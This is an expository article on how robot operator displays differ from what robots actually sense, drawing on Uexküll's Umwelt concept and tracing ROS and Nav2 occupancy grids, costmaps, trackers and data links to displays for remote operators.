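# Operator displays and what a robot senses: the gap between them and its consequences for human oversight

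## What a robot senses and what its operator sees

An operator display is the screen through which a person, the operator, monitors, advises or steers a robot. The operator may stand next to the robot or sit in a control room in another city. Many displays show a top-down map with the robot's position, labelled objects and a line for the path ahead. The robot instead acts on distance readings, on probabilities and cost values that software computes from those readings, or on the internal activity of a neural network. The display therefore includes some things that don't influence the robot and omits some that do. This gap matters for human oversight because an operator who is wrong about what a robot has detected is likely to misjudge when to step in.

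A small simulated robot from a programming exercise is a very simple example of the gap. Its world is 300 units wide and 200 deep, with a long corridor and several rooms whose walls are orange, yellow, red and blue. A pink box stands in the yellow room. The robot has a camera that produces images 128 pixels wide and 64 high, and two range sensors at the front, left and right, that each reach 20 units. A student watching from above sees the whole layout at once.

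The program that steers the robot reads only the two range sensors. While both return their maximum value, meaning nothing is within range, the robot drives straight ahead. If the left reading drops below the maximum, the robot slows and turns one way; if only the right reading drops, it turns the other way. A counter holds each turn for a few steps before the program responds to new readings. The program has no other rules and does not use colour, so painting every wall grey would not change its commands. The student notices the pink box at once, but the program can register it only as a number below 20, as it does a wall.

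Showing the operator the picture from the robot's own camera would not help much with this robot. The picture accurately records what the camera captured, but an operator who used it to explain why the robot turned would be wrong, because the controller never reads the camera. In the next part of the exercise, the student hides the top-down view and drives to the pink box using the camera picture, the two range readings and an indicator that lights when the robot is stuck, so the student and the program steer the same robot using different information.

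Adding sensors does not turn a robot's data into a floor plan either. *Perceptual Distortions and Autonomous Representation Learning in a Minimal Robotic System* (Warutumo and wa Maina, 2025) describes a simulation of a two-wheeled robot with a compass and sixteen distance sensors spaced evenly around its body. The robot wandered at random in a square arena ten metres on a side, with new wheel speeds every five seconds. For a given moment, the researchers found the other moments with the most similar sensor readings and plotted where the robot had been. They also worked out what shapes straight lines and grids on the arena floor made in the space of sensor readings. The result was a distorted version of the arena whose structure still corresponded to the physical layout. Some of the distortion arises because two spots out of range of every wall give the same distance readings, however far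 apart they are. The simulation left out most of the noise of a physical machine, so the distortion comes largely from the placement and limits of the sensors.

### Umwelt and Merkwelt

In the early twentieth century, the Baltic German biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1864–1944) used the word *Umwelt* for the world as a particular creature can sense it and act on it. *A stroll through the worlds of robots and animals* (Ziemke and Sharkey, 2001) retells his best-known example, a tick that hangs motionless on a branch until a mammal passes underneath. Butyric acid from the mammal's skin glands makes the tick let go and drop. The touch of hair then makes it crawl, and the warmth of skin makes it bore in and drink. A mammal gives off hundreds of stimuli, but the tick's behaviour depends on these three. Uexküll wrote that "security is more important than wealth", and he thought this narrowness was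 an advantage because it makes the tick's actions reliable.

Uexküll called the part of the Umwelt that a creature can sense its *Merkwelt*, and the part it can act on its *Wirkwelt*. For steering, the simulated robot in the corridor has a Merkwelt of two numbers. The camera adds to what the robot records but not to what its controller can respond to. Uexküll's terms don't separate recording from responding very sharply, but the distinction matters a good deal for displays.

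In *What Is It Like to Be a Robot?*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks traces his use of the word Merkwelt to a 1986 laboratory memo. He was criticizing the artificial intelligence of the time, in which programmers described the world in human categories. A program might represent a chair as something to sit on, which is useless to a wheeled robot that cannot sit. Brooks argued that every kind of robot has its own nonhuman set of sensors and therefore its own Merkwelt. He prefers the term to Umwelt because it lets him discuss sensing without getting far into the question of consciousness.

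Brooks also claims that the people who build a robot can, in theory, know everything it senses, because they chose its sensors, can measure their limits, and can follow each value through the wiring and the code. Biologists, by contrast, have to guess at an animal's Merkwelt from its anatomy and from experiments, and an animal that doesn't react to something may have sensed it and simply not care.

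The early Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner from iRobot, a company Brooks co-founded, comes close to confirming this. Its only sensors were bump sensors, sensors for drops in the floor, a detector for infrared beams from the charging station and from a "virtual wall" that the owner could set up, and internal sensors for battery voltage and a full dirt bin. Its makers knew these sensors well but still failed to predict what the robot would do in homes, because they underestimated how much dirt it would pick up. In the model apartment where they tested prototypes, the bin never got close to full in one cleaning, so they simply had the robot stop when it did fill up. In customers' homes, Roombas began stopping under beds, where nobody had cleaned for years, and the owners had to crawl in after them.

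Learned components also weaken the claim. When a neural network interprets the camera image, an engineer can still record every input and output value, but it is much harder to tell what in the image produced a given output. Brooks points to synthetic images that look like noise or abstract patterns to people but that a network labels with near-total confidence. He concludes that robots will be subject to illusions quite unlike human ones.

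Robots can also sense things that people cannot. Brooks expected household robots to pick up the Bluetooth and WiFi signals of phones and watches, so that a robot might detect a particular person approaching from behind without turning a camera. People, including operators watching a screen, also interpret what they see, so human vision is not a neutral standard for judging a robot's. Brooks examined a picture by the psychologist Akiyoshi Kitaoka in which people see red strawberries. He found that red outweighed both green and blue in only 122 of its 734,449 pixels, and those pixels look grey on their own.

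### A mower and its apples

Soma and Herstad's *Turning Away from an Anthropocentric View on Robotics* applies Uexküll's scheme to Roberto, a robotic lawnmower with a sparse Merkwelt. A boundary wire runs around the edge of the lawn, and a guide wire leads out from the charging station. The mower detects the boundary wire only when it gets close, and may cross it by a few centimetres before turning back. It follows the guide wire to and from the charger and otherwise ignores it. It also has a crash sensor, stops its knives when someone lifts it, and monitors its charge and the time of day.

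Between these events the mower travels across the lawn in an irregular pattern, and nothing in its data corresponds to a tree, a chair or a flowerpot. Soma and Herstad describe every obstacle as a "crash-object", because the mower registers an obstacle only when it hits one. When it hits a garden table, for example, it stops, turns and drives off in another direction, without planning a route around the table.

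In late summer, apples fall from a tree in the garden. They do not trigger the crash sensor, so the mower drives over them, the knives jam and the machine shuts down until someone frees it. It also gets stuck on a small slope when the grass is wet from rain or dew. The apples are missing from the mower's Merkwelt because none of its sensors register them. Climbing the wet slope is beyond its Wirkwelt because its motors cannot push it up. Uexküll held that every animal fits its world equally completely. Soma and Herstad use the two failures to show that the mower does not fit its garden this way.

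This is one mower in one garden, but the argument rests mainly on the mower's parts list, so more gardens would not add much. The owner at the window can see the apples clearly, but a screen that reproduced the mower's sensor readings exactly would show an open lawn until the knives jammed. To foresee the jam, a person needs to see the garden and know what the mower can detect.

### Whether a robot has an Umwelt at all

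Uexküll meant the word "Umwelt" for living things, and scholars have disputed whether it applies to machines. In *Does a robot have an Umwelt?*, Emmeche (2001) defines an Umwelt as the world an organism *experiences*, distinct from its habitat as a scientist would describe it and from its niche in an ecosystem. He then presents the arguments for and against robots having one.

The argument that robots have an Umwelt starts from the claim that an Umwelt requires only a circuit in which information passes from sensors to motors and the resulting movement changes what the sensors pick up. Simple robots have such a circuit, as did Elmer, one of the light-seeking electronic "tortoises" that the neurophysiologist Grey Walter built in the late 1940s. So robots have an Umwelt and, on Emmeche's definition, there is something it is like to be one.

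Opponents accept that the circuit exists but deny that it is enough. They argue that only a creature that is already an active subject can have an Umwelt, and that only living things are active subjects. Emmeche concedes that this can look like assuming the conclusion, but he replies that a purely functional test is far too broad because a steam engine's governor would also pass it. He adds that people have a reason to attribute experience to a dog that they don't have for a robot, because the dog's nervous system shares an evolutionary origin with their own. He concludes that robots are only partly "situated" in their surroundings. He also suggests that experience may be a precondition for the fluent movement of higher animals, but admits that nobody has proved this and that perhaps nobody could.

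Ziemke and Sharkey reach a similar conclusion by considering purpose. Engineers have built a robot that follows a male cricket's calling song, as a female cricket does. The female is looking for a mate, but the robot has no "life-task" of this kind, and its designer or an observer judges whether it has succeeded. Ziemke and Sharkey aimed this objection at learning robots from the start, so the fact that robots now learn far more of their behaviour than they did in 2001 does not answer it. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues similarly that a system is autonomous, in the sense the paper defends, only if it has a body that sustains and regulates itself.

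Some of the disagreement is about what the word "Umwelt" means. Tønnessen's *Uexküllian phenomenology* takes as a basic premise that a first-person perspective exists throughout the living world, and on that reading a lifeless machine hardly qualifies. Ziemke's *On the epigenesis of meaning in robots and organisms* (2002) reports a looser reading from the semiotician Winfried Nöth, who gave four reasons for saying that robots have an Umwelt: they sense only part of their surroundings, they process stimuli selectively, they can hold internal representations of what they sense, and they have organs or modules for perceiving and acting. Nöth also denied that a robot has any ultimate goal of its own. Both of Nöth's positions are compatible, because the four reasons concern sensing and acting, and the denial concerns whose purposes the sensing serves.

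Ziemke also discusses Jordan Zlatev's stronger proposal that a robot with a humanlike body, upbringing and social life might come to have a mind. Ziemke doubts this, arguing that such a robot would still be a set of mechanical parts controlled by programs, without the integration of a living body.

An operator can leave open whether a robot has experiences, because in the functional sense a robot's Umwelt is whatever its sensors can register and its motors can affect. Nobody in the dispute denies that the mower registers collisions but not apples. Practitioners already use the concept this way. *Real-time Learning and Evolution in Robotic Art Installations* (2026) recommends it to artists who work with adaptive robots and need a feel for how the machine's world differs from their own.

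### What operators do

Operators differ in how much of a robot's software their judgement can influence. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (Shi, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) clarifies the terms for road vehicles, and most of the scheme also applies to other mobile robots. It divides the vehicle's software into three stages. The *sense* stage locates the vehicle and identifies and tracks the objects around it. The *plan* stage chooses a manoeuvre, a path and a speed. The *act* stage controls steering, throttle and brakes.

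Remote monitoring means observing and assessing the data that the vehicle sends. Shi and colleagues treat it as part of remote assistance and remote driving, since a person can only monitor well with a defined idea of what to look for. In remote assistance, a distant person gives advice or information to a vehicle that continues to drive itself. They might identify an object, interpret another road user's hand gesture or approve a manoeuvre that the vehicle has proposed. In remote driving, the distant person controls the steering and braking in real time.

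An operator is assisting a robot if their input goes to the sense or plan stage of its software, and driving it if their input goes straight to the act stage. The equipment they use doesn't matter. Suppose a vehicle has stopped because it classified a shadow as an obstacle. The operator turns a steering wheel and presses a pedal to indicate "drive over it", and the software extracts only that answer, then drives on by itself. This is assistance, although someone watching the operator would call it driving.

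Assistance can be riskier than the word suggests. If an operator marks an area as drivable where the vehicle has detected an object, the vehicle may disregard its own detection. Its collision avoidance can then no longer be relied on there, and safety depends on the operator having judged the scene correctly. Shi and colleagues therefore require continuous monitoring when an assistant directs a vehicle beyond the conditions it was designed for.

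Before the operator sees that picture, the vehicle encodes its sensor data for transmission over the network, the control centre decodes it, and software at either end may alter it to suit a human viewer. Some vehicles may need extra cameras solely to give the operator additional views, or software that stitches several camera images into one. An operator could then be looking at images that the driving software never uses, as in the case of the student in front of the corridor robot's camera.

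### Situation awareness and how to test it

Researchers call what an operator needs *situation awareness*. It has three levels: perceiving what is present, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next. The mower's owner reaches the first level by seeing apples on the grass, the second by understanding that the mower can't detect them, and the third by expecting the knives to jam. A display can support one level but not the next, as when a sharp picture of the garden shows the apples but gives no information about the mower's sensors.

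An operator can get good results without good awareness, either through luck or because the robot needs no help. The usual test of awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley developed for simulators. The experimenter stops the simulation during the task, blanks the display and asks the operator what the situation was just before the stop. The task then resumes, and the experimenter later compares the answers with what was actually happening.

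*Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* recommends pausing the task at random moments to question the operator, because this detects differences better than saving the questions for the end. The questions should be clear, concern only what matters to the operator's task, and have answers that are plainly right or wrong. In a related method, the Situation Present Assessment Method, the operator answers questions while the task continues, which makes it easier to use where nobody can freeze the scene, such as in real traffic.

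Two experiments measured situation awareness by pausing the task and asking participants questions. In *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (2025), 66 people worked with two simulated ground vehicles. The simulation paused five times in each run, and participants answered one question for each level of situation awareness (perception, comprehension and projection). *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?* (2026) used this method outside a simulator to compare augmented-reality and mobile interfaces. At three points in the task, the experimenters turned the headset display white, had the participant stand still and paused the robot, then asked six questions, three about the surroundings and three about the robot. They planned the pauses in advance around events, such as a remote-controlled car crossing the robot's path, so the questions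 tested awareness of those events but not awareness during quieter periods.

SAGAT has a good record. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of reviews across several fields, reports an analysis of 152 studies in which SAGAT detected the difference researchers expected in 85.5% of cases. The figure was 94% among the 64 studies that used it as intended, with proper freezes, enough participants and separate analysis by level or by question. These percentages measure agreement with the researchers' expectations, which may have been wrong in some of the cases where SAGAT found no difference.

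An experimenter can use a record of the world to check someone's answer about where the nearest obstacle is, but needs the robot's own data to check an answer about whether the robot has detected it. Someone who watches Roberto from the kitchen window, for example, could correctly locate every apple on the lawn and still wrongly expect the mower to steer around them.

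## How a top-down operator display is built

Suppose a wheeled robot is driving along a warehouse aisle and a crate stands two metres in front of its laser scanner. An operator in another building sees the crate as a dark square on a map. The scanner data reaches the screen through a chain of programs, each of which drops some of its input and often adds other information. On robots that run ROS (the Robot Operating System, an open-source collection of robot software), anyone can follow this chain in published code. Nav2, the navigation software for the current version of ROS, also documents its default settings, which affect a good deal of what the operator sees.

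### From a laser pulse to a point on the map

The scanner sends out pulses of light in a fan of directions, times the reflections, and outputs a list of distances. ROS's *LaserScan*, the standard format for one sweep of a flat scanner, holds the time of the first ray, the angles of the first and last rays, the angle and time between neighbouring rays, and the distances in metres. It has an optional field for the brightness of each reflection but none for objects. If the crate is half a metre wide and the rays are half a degree apart, the crate appears as a run of about 28 readings close to 2.0 metres, with larger readings on either side.

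A ray that clips the edge of the crate may reflect partly from the crate and partly from the wall behind it, and the scanner can then report a distance between the two, where nothing stands. In *NimbRo Rescue*, Schwarz, Rodehutskors and colleagues (2018) describe handling such readings on Momaro, a robot with four legs ending in wheels that their University of Bonn team entered in the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US contest for disaster-response robots. Their software compared the angles between neighbouring measurements and deleted the suspect ones before building a map.

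A robot can also move during a sweep. At one metre per second, with a scanner that takes a tenth of a second per sweep, it travels ten centimetres between the first ray and the last. Ignoring this movement would put parts of the aisle in the wrong place, so the format records the time between rays. Momaro needed a larger correction because its scanner had to turn through a full rotation to build each 3D scan, and its springy legs let the body sway in ways that the wheels did not register. Schwarz and colleagues used an inertial sensor beside the scanner to work out how the head had moved, then shifted the measurements to match, which produced a point cloud.

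At this stage each point gives the crate's position relative to the scanner, which moves with the robot. The next program converts the points into coordinates fixed to the building. Suppose the scanner is 0.1 metres ahead of the robot's centre, and the robot is 10 metres east and 5 metres north of the map's origin, facing north. A reading of 2.0 metres straight ahead then puts the front of the crate 10 metres east and 7.1 metres north of the origin.

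This conversion requires an estimate of the robot's own position and heading. Counting wheel turns gives an estimate that changes smoothly but drifts as the robot drives. A localisation program corrects the drift by comparing sensor readings with a map, but its estimate can change in jumps. Open Robotics' *Coordinate Frames for Mobile Platforms*, the ROS standard, recommends the smooth estimate as a short-term local reference and the corrected one as a long-term reference. On a display that uses the corrected estimate, the robot's icon can jump sideways while the real robot drives in a straight line. A robot in an unmapped place has to build the map and find its position in it at the same time, which engineers call simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM).

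Errors in the position estimate shift everything the robot detects on the map. If the estimated heading is three degrees off, the crate appears 11 centimetres to one side of its true position, about two cells on a map with five-centimetre cells, even if the laser measured perfectly. The estimate also has to be recent. According to *costmap_2d*, the documentation for an earlier version of ROS's navigation software, a position 0.2 seconds out of date may be tolerable but one 8 seconds out of date is not, and the software stops the robot once the delay exceeds a limit set by the user.

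### The occupancy grid

A single reading is weak evidence that a crate is there, since it could come from a stray reflection or a passing person. An occupancy grid accumulates evidence over many readings. The roboticists Hans Moravec and Alberto Elfes introduced the method in 1985, and *OctoMap* (Hornung, Wurm and colleagues, 2013) extended it into an open-source program that divides space into small cubes. The input is a set of laser points and the scanner's position, and the output is the probability that each cell is occupied.

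For each ray, the program traces a line from the scanner to the measured point. The cell at the end of the line gets a hit, and every cell the line crossed on the way gets a miss, because the light passed through it. Cells behind the crate get neither a hit nor a miss.

The program stores each cell's probability P as its log-odds, l = ln(P/(1 − P)), so that it can update the cell by simple addition. A cell with no evidence either way has P = 0.5 and therefore l = 0. Each new reading changes the value as follows:

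l_new = l_old + ln(p/(1 − p))

Here p is the probability that the cell is occupied, given only the new reading. Hornung and colleagues used 0.7 for a hit and 0.4 for a miss, which worked best in their experiments with laser scanners in mostly unchanging places. A hit adds ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.847, and a miss adds ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.405.

If five rays in a row end in the crate's cell, its log-odds rise to 4.24. The formula P = 1/(1 + e^(−l)) converts this to a probability of about 0.99. Two hits and two misses give log-odds of 0.884, or a probability of about 0.71. This still favours an obstacle because a hit counts for about twice as much as a miss. The order of the readings does not affect the sum, so 0.71 could result from a crate that someone has just taken away or a thin table leg that every other ray misses.

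Plain addition makes a map slow to change. After a hundred hits, the crate's cell would need 209 misses before its probability of being occupied fell below 0.5. OctoMap therefore limits the log-odds to between −2 and 3.5, which correspond to probabilities of 0.12 and 0.97. With these limits, five hits give 0.97 instead of 0.99, and nine misses then bring the cell back below 0.5. A cell at the lower limit needs three hits to rise above 0.5, so a new crate appears on the map faster than a removed one disappears.

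The addition also treats every reading as independent evidence, which is often untrue. If a robot is standing still and a scratch on the scanner's window produces a false reading in every sweep, the nonexistent obstacle reaches the cap after five sweeps, or half a second at ten sweeps per second. A probability of 0.97 therefore reflects how many readings agreed, under a fixed assumption about how reliable each one is.

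Hornung and colleagues ran into another problem when a scanner swept across a flat surface at a shallow angle. One scan line would hit a cell, and the next would pass through that cell to reach a point slightly further away and count as a miss. This left holes in solid surfaces on the map. They fixed this by processing the whole sweep as one point cloud and ignoring misses in any cell that the cloud had hit.

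Unlike a point cloud, the grid can distinguish space the robot has found empty from space it has never measured. OctoMap creates no cells for unmeasured space. The area behind the crate is therefore unknown in the grid, whereas a point cloud would show it as blank, just like the empty floor in front.

### The costmap

A path planner needs a measure of how undesirable it would be for the robot's centre to enter each cell, and the costmap supplies this as a number from 0 to 255. Its inputs are live sensor readings and, in many setups, a stored map of the building. It does not usually carry over the occupancy probabilities. In the ROS software, a live reading marks a cell as occupied or clears it, and each cell in the underlying grid is free, occupied or unknown. Nav2's *Costmap 2D* shows that the current software also reads a stored map as three values unless someone changes the setting. By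 default, then, the planner cannot distinguish a cell with a probability of 0.71 from one at 0.97.

The software also discards most of the height information. The ROS costmap is flat, so the software merges each vertical column of cells into one, and a table and a shoe at the same spot get the same cost. In Nav2's example configuration, one occupied cell makes the whole column an obstacle, and the software ignores anything more than two metres above the floor. By default, Nav2 treats unknown space, such as the area behind the crate, as free.

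The software then inflates each obstacle by the size of the robot. A planner can work much faster if it treats the robot as a single point, but a point could pass within a centimetre of the crate and a real robot could not. Inflation widens the crate instead. Nav2's *inflation_layer.hpp* (2026) contains the rule. The obstacle's own cell gets the "lethal" cost. Cells closer to it than the robot's inscribed radius, which is the distance from the robot's centre to the nearest point on its edge, get the "inscribed" cost, because a robot centred there would certainly touch the obstacle. In a file of constants by the programmer Eitan Marder-Eppstein, these costs are 254 and 253, and 255 stands for unknown. Further out, the cost falls with distance d:

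cost = 252 × e^(−k(d − r))

Here r is the inscribed radius and k is a scaling factor that sets how steeply the cost falls. The software rounds the result down. According to Nav2's *Inflation Layer Parameters*, k is 10 by default and inflation stops 0.55 metres from the obstacle. The example configuration uses a round robot with a radius of 0.22 metres and sets k to 1. For a robot of that size, leaving out the small safety margin that Nav2 adds to its outline, the rule gives these costs around the crate:

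| Distance from the crate | Cost with k = 10 | Cost with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 254 | 254 |
| 0.10 m | 253 | 253 |
| 0.30 m | 113 | 232 |
| 0.40 m | 41 | 210 |
| 0.50 m | 15 | 190 |
| 0.60 m | 0 | 0 |

On a screen that shows the costmap, the crate has a coloured halo. The halo reflects the robot as much as the crate, since a wider robot in the same aisle would produce a wider halo. Changing k alters the halo's shading even when the crate and the robot stay the same.

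Robots that are not round need a further check. A long, narrow robot may fit beside the crate when it faces along the aisle but hit the crate when it turns. ROS's *Inflation Costmap Plugin* describes a "possibly circumscribed" cost for places where a collision depends on which way the robot points, and leaves the planner to test the robot's exact outline there.

People can also write costs into the map by hand. A warehouse manager might mark a loading bay as off limits, and Nav2 has a filter for such keep-out zones. A cell with a high cost may therefore be empty floor, and an operator who assumes every dark area is an object will sometimes be wrong.

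Nav2's example configuration runs two costmaps at once, and a display can show either. The global one covers the mapped building and updates once per second. The local one covers a square three metres on a side that moves with the robot, and it updates five times per second using the smooth position estimate.

### Labels and the planned path

Both grids record only which cells are occupied, not what occupies them. A box labelled "crate" on the screen comes from an object detector, usually a neural network, which takes in a camera image or a point cloud and puts out a list of boxes, each with a category and a confidence score. A tracker then matches the boxes from one moment to the next and gives each object an identity and a speed. A box that stays 7.1 metres north for ten frames belongs to a stationary object, while one that moves 15 centimetres in a tenth of a second belongs to something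 travelling at 1.5 metres per second, such as a person walking. Trackers commonly wait for several matching detections before they confirm an object, and they keep it briefly when the detector misses it, so a box on the screen may mark a predicted position.

How much a robot relies on labels depends on its design. A self-driving car needs objects' categories and speeds to predict, for example, what a cyclist will do next. A warehouse robot can get around the crate using only the costmap. If its display also labels the crate, the label may be only for the operator, in which case a wrong label would not change the robot's path.

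The path planner uses the costmap, the robot's position and the goal to search for a route with a low total cost. It outputs a sequence of positions, which the display joins into a line. With the default settings, a cell 0.3 metres from the crate has a cost of 113, against 15 for a cell 0.5 metres away, so the planner will choose a slightly longer route to keep further from the crate. Another program, the controller, turns the route into wheel speeds while checking the local costmap. The controller can depart from the route to avoid something new, so the line shows the planned route, which the robot may not follow exactly.

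### Sending the data to the operator

All of this happens on the robot, and a wireless link rarely has room for everything. The 2015 DARPA contest made the shortage extreme on purpose. While Momaro was indoors, the link to its operators carried only 9,600 bits per second, with one-second bursts of 300 million bits per second in between. The bursts came more often as the run went on. Schwarz and colleagues put whatever changed quickly on the slow, steady channel:

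| Data sent once per second | Average size in bits |
|---|---|
| One camera image, 160 by 120 pixels | 6,000 |
| Joint positions | 736 |
| State of the base, including balance and motor temperature | 472 |
| Laser points outlining the hand and nearby objects | 250 |
| Position and orientation of the robot | 136 |
| Loudness at the right hand's microphone | 8 |

The eight bits for loudness were enough for the operators to tell whether the robot had switched on a drill. Full-size images from all seven cameras and a compressed point cloud of the surroundings were larger and got through only during bursts. A computer on the robot's side of the link stored the latest data and sent it continuously, so whatever got through was recent. The operators' station then used position data from the slow channel to put the map in the right place. The display could therefore show the robot's position from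 one second earlier on a map made from older data.

The operators received a thinned and clipped copy of the robot's own map. Two of the nine crew members had the job of clearing unwanted artefacts from it and highlighting parts of it for the colleague who controlled the arms. The display was therefore partly a human product in this case, though few robots have a crew that large.

Ordinary robots face a milder version of the same choice. By default, Nav2 updates its costmap five times per second but publishes it only once per second because, according to the documentation, publishing more often makes the display smoother but uses more bandwidth. Foxglove, whose visualization software many ROS developers use, supports a mixed method in which the robot sends the full grid once or twice per second and the changed parts more often, though it recommends no single rate. Stored 3D maps can also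 be made smaller. OctoMap's most compact file format records only whether each cell is free, occupied or unknown and discards the probabilities. In this format, even maps of large outdoor areas took up less than 15 megabytes.

### Real displays

The last program draws the grids, points, boxes and paths as a picture. Someone has to choose a colour for each range of values and decide which layers to show. ROS users typically do this in RViz, a tool that draws the robot and its data in a 3D scene, or in Foxglove. ROS documentation for Foxglove describes separate panels for the 3D scene, camera images and the status of the robot's programs, which the user can rearrange. In the 3D panel, the user picks one colour for unknown cells and another for values outside the normal range. An operator who did not set up the display has to learn what these colours mean.

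The drawing program can also add things the robot's sensors have not detected. Foxglove's *Announcing*, a product notice, describes a feature that places street maps or satellite images under the robot's data, aligned by satellite positioning. The result looks like a single scene, but a lorry parked in the satellite image may have left months ago.

RViz suits developers, who want access to every layer. *Hector UI* (Fabian and von Stryk, 2025) is a simpler interface built on top of it for rescue and inspection robots at the Technical University of Darmstadt. Most of the screen shows the robot in 3D among its fused sensor data, and the operator can switch to a flat view from directly above. A dashboard holds the battery and connection status, two camera views, buttons for the robot's automatic functions and an emergency stop. The on-screen stop sends its command over the ordinary network, so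 Fabian and von Stryk advise against relying on it in critical situations.

Hector UI shows each camera view's frame rate and delay in the corner, so the operator can tell how old the picture is. It also changes the colours of the whole interface with the robot's operating mode, because operators had sometimes bumped the robot into things when they thought the gamepad was controlling the arm but it was set to drive.

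CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, developed an interface for robots that explore tunnels and later used it in an underground DARPA contest. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) describes the interface's four panels as they appeared in a simulator study of novice and expert operators. The main panel, in the center, shows the robot and its planned path on a 3D map that the robot builds as it moves. The operator can click on the map to add waypoints, which appear in a task list in the left panel, next to an emergency stop. The top-right panel shows images from the front and rear cameras, and a status panel below it lists errors and the state of the network connection.

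Waymo's driverless taxis can request help from a human agent, and the company's *Fleet response* describes what that agent sees. The display has live pictures from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D scene of what the car perceives around it, and the agent can rewind the feeds to see how a situation arose. The car usually sends a question, such as which lane some oddly placed traffic cones are meant to close. The agent can answer it, tell the car to use a particular lane or, in the most complex cases, suggest a path. The car's software uses the answer along with its own data to decide what to do, and keeps driving the car throughout. Having both views is useful because an agent who sees five cones in the camera picture and only three in the 3D scene has found a likely reason for the question.

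### Why designers choose the view from above

A top-down display is appealing largely because the robot's software already has to put all its data into one set of map coordinates to plan a path. Readings from the laser, a depth camera and a second robot can then be drawn on the same map as an architect's floor plan. A camera picture is much harder to combine with other data, because each pixel gives a direction but no distance. The map also continues to show objects the robot has driven past, such as a crate, after they leave a forward-facing camera's view.

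A flat view from directly above draws a metre at the same length everywhere, so an operator can compare the gap beside the crate with the width of the robot. In a camera picture, a wide gap far away and a narrow one close by can look the same. Fabian and von Stryk found the map view more useful than the cameras for judging doorways in a nuclear plant with flat floors, but trusted it less on the rough ground of a rescue contest, where the robot's estimate of its own position was often unstable. Commands are also easier to give on a map, because a click gives the planner a position it can use directly. A click on a camera picture gives only a direction, so the software must first work out how far away the target is.

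A top-down display saves bandwidth only under certain conditions. Nav2's default costmap is five metres square with ten-centimetre cells, so its 2,500 cells take 2,500 bytes at one byte each. An uncompressed full-HD colour picture takes about 6.2 million bytes. Compression narrows the difference a great deal, and Momaro's tiny camera images took only about 750 bytes each, less than the uncompressed costmap. The larger saving is possible because walls do not move. Once the map has reached the operator's computer, Momaro's position and orientation data, at 136 bits per second, is enough to update the robot's place on it, whereas a camera picture changes almost completely whenever the robot turns. A dense 3D map does not give this saving while the robot is still exploring, and the Bonn team could send theirs only in the bursts.

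A top-down view also hides height and tilt, which matter little for a robot in a warehouse aisle but a lot for one that climbs rubble on tracks. Hector UI therefore adds a small side view of the robot that shows its flipper angles and how far it is leaning.

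## Where the display departs from the robot's perception

On a robot with separate programs for perception, mapping and planning, each program passes the next a list, grid or path that a display can also draw, so a display could closely match the planner's data. In practice, it may leave data out, add things no sensor has measured, replace uncertain data with a single value, lag behind the robot, or show different data from what the planner reads. Sometimes the robot's own data has the same fault, in which case the display can accurately show the operator what the robot is acting on while both the display and the robot's data are wrong about the world.

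### What the display leaves out

Suppose a mapping program assigns a probability of 0.99 to a cell that holds a crate and 0.71 to one that holds a thin table leg. ROS's map server, which loads saved maps for other programs, uses two thresholds to sort cells into three groups. In the ROS Wiki's example, cells above 0.65 count as completely occupied, those below 0.196 as completely free, and the rest as unknown. The current defaults in Nav2's *Map Saver* are 0.65 and 0.25. With either pair, the crate and the table leg appear in the same black. A cell at 0.6, which is more likely than not to hold an object, appears in the same grey as a cell that no ray has reached.

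The black cell matches the planner's data, but the operator has less reason to check the table leg with a camera before sending the robot past it.

Other filters remove whole objects. Many of the points from a car's laser scanner lie on the road, and software has to separate them from obstacles. *Scan Ground Filter* documents how Autoware, open-source software for self-driving vehicles, does this. The filter divides the point cloud into one-degree slices around the vehicle, sorts the points in each slice by distance, and predicts the height of the ground from the cells it has just processed. By default, it generally treats a point as an obstacle only if it rises steeply from the ground before it and stands more than 0.2 metres above the predicted ground. A brick ten centimetres high therefore counts as road, and the filter deletes its points.

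Lowering the limit would keep the brick but would also make the filter treat bumps and errors in its ground estimate as obstacles. Other settings involve a similar trade-off. According to Autoware's documentation for a faster version of the filter, larger cells give a smoother estimate of the ground but may miss small objects.

The effect of the missing brick depends on who is driving. Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* shows that the filtered points also go to the planner, so a self-driving car may have no record of the brick either, unless another detector picks it up. When a person drives remotely, the brick is missing only from the display. In *Revisiting Direct Control*, Kuczma, Tadeja and Nowicki (2026) used the same filter at its default height for people driving a car-sized vehicle remotely, "to avoid overloading the operators". They don't report losing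 an obstacle this way, but under the filter's rule, a driver with only the laser view could not have seen one as low as the brick.

### What the display adds

A laser reading is a single distance in a single direction, which is awkward to draw. In *Ecological Displays for Robot Interaction*, Ricks, Nielsen and Goodrich describe a 2004 display that drew the robot as a red cylinder, each laser reading as a green barrel and each sonar reading as a blue one. The barrels had a width, a height and a far side that the sensors had not measured, and a flat wall appeared as a row of barrels. The colours did distinguish the two sensors, which was useful because the sonar was much less accurate than the laser but was the only sensor that covered the area behind the robot.

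The display's drawing of the robot can also mislead the operator. Nav2's planner uses either a radius or an outline for the robot's body, and other software can change the outline while the robot is working, for instance when the robot picks up a pallet. If the display still showed the robot without the pallet, the operator could see a gap that looked wide enough, but the planner would not route the robot through it.

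Stored maps add much more to the display. In the example configuration in ROS's costmap documentation, the robot adds obstacles to the map only within 2.5 metres and clears them only within 3 metres. In a 20-metre warehouse aisle, the operator sees complete shelves on both sides, but current readings can change only the nearest 3 metres. The rest comes from the stored map or earlier readings. The planner uses this older data too, so the route on the screen may run through a pallet that someone left at the far end an hour ago.

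Trackers can also keep a moving object on the screen without a current measurement. Autoware's tracker moves each object to its predicted position ten times per second, so a cyclist's box can keep moving smoothly across the screen when the detector briefly misses the cyclist. Another Autoware program estimates the state of pedestrian signals that the cameras cannot see. An operator who sees one of these signals drawn in red cannot tell that the color is an estimate unless the display marks it as one.

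None of this is necessarily a mistake. Briefly estimating a cyclist's position is safer than dropping the cyclist from the planner's data whenever the detector misses a frame. But measured and estimated objects can look identical on the display, which is a problem for the operator.

### Labels in place of probabilities

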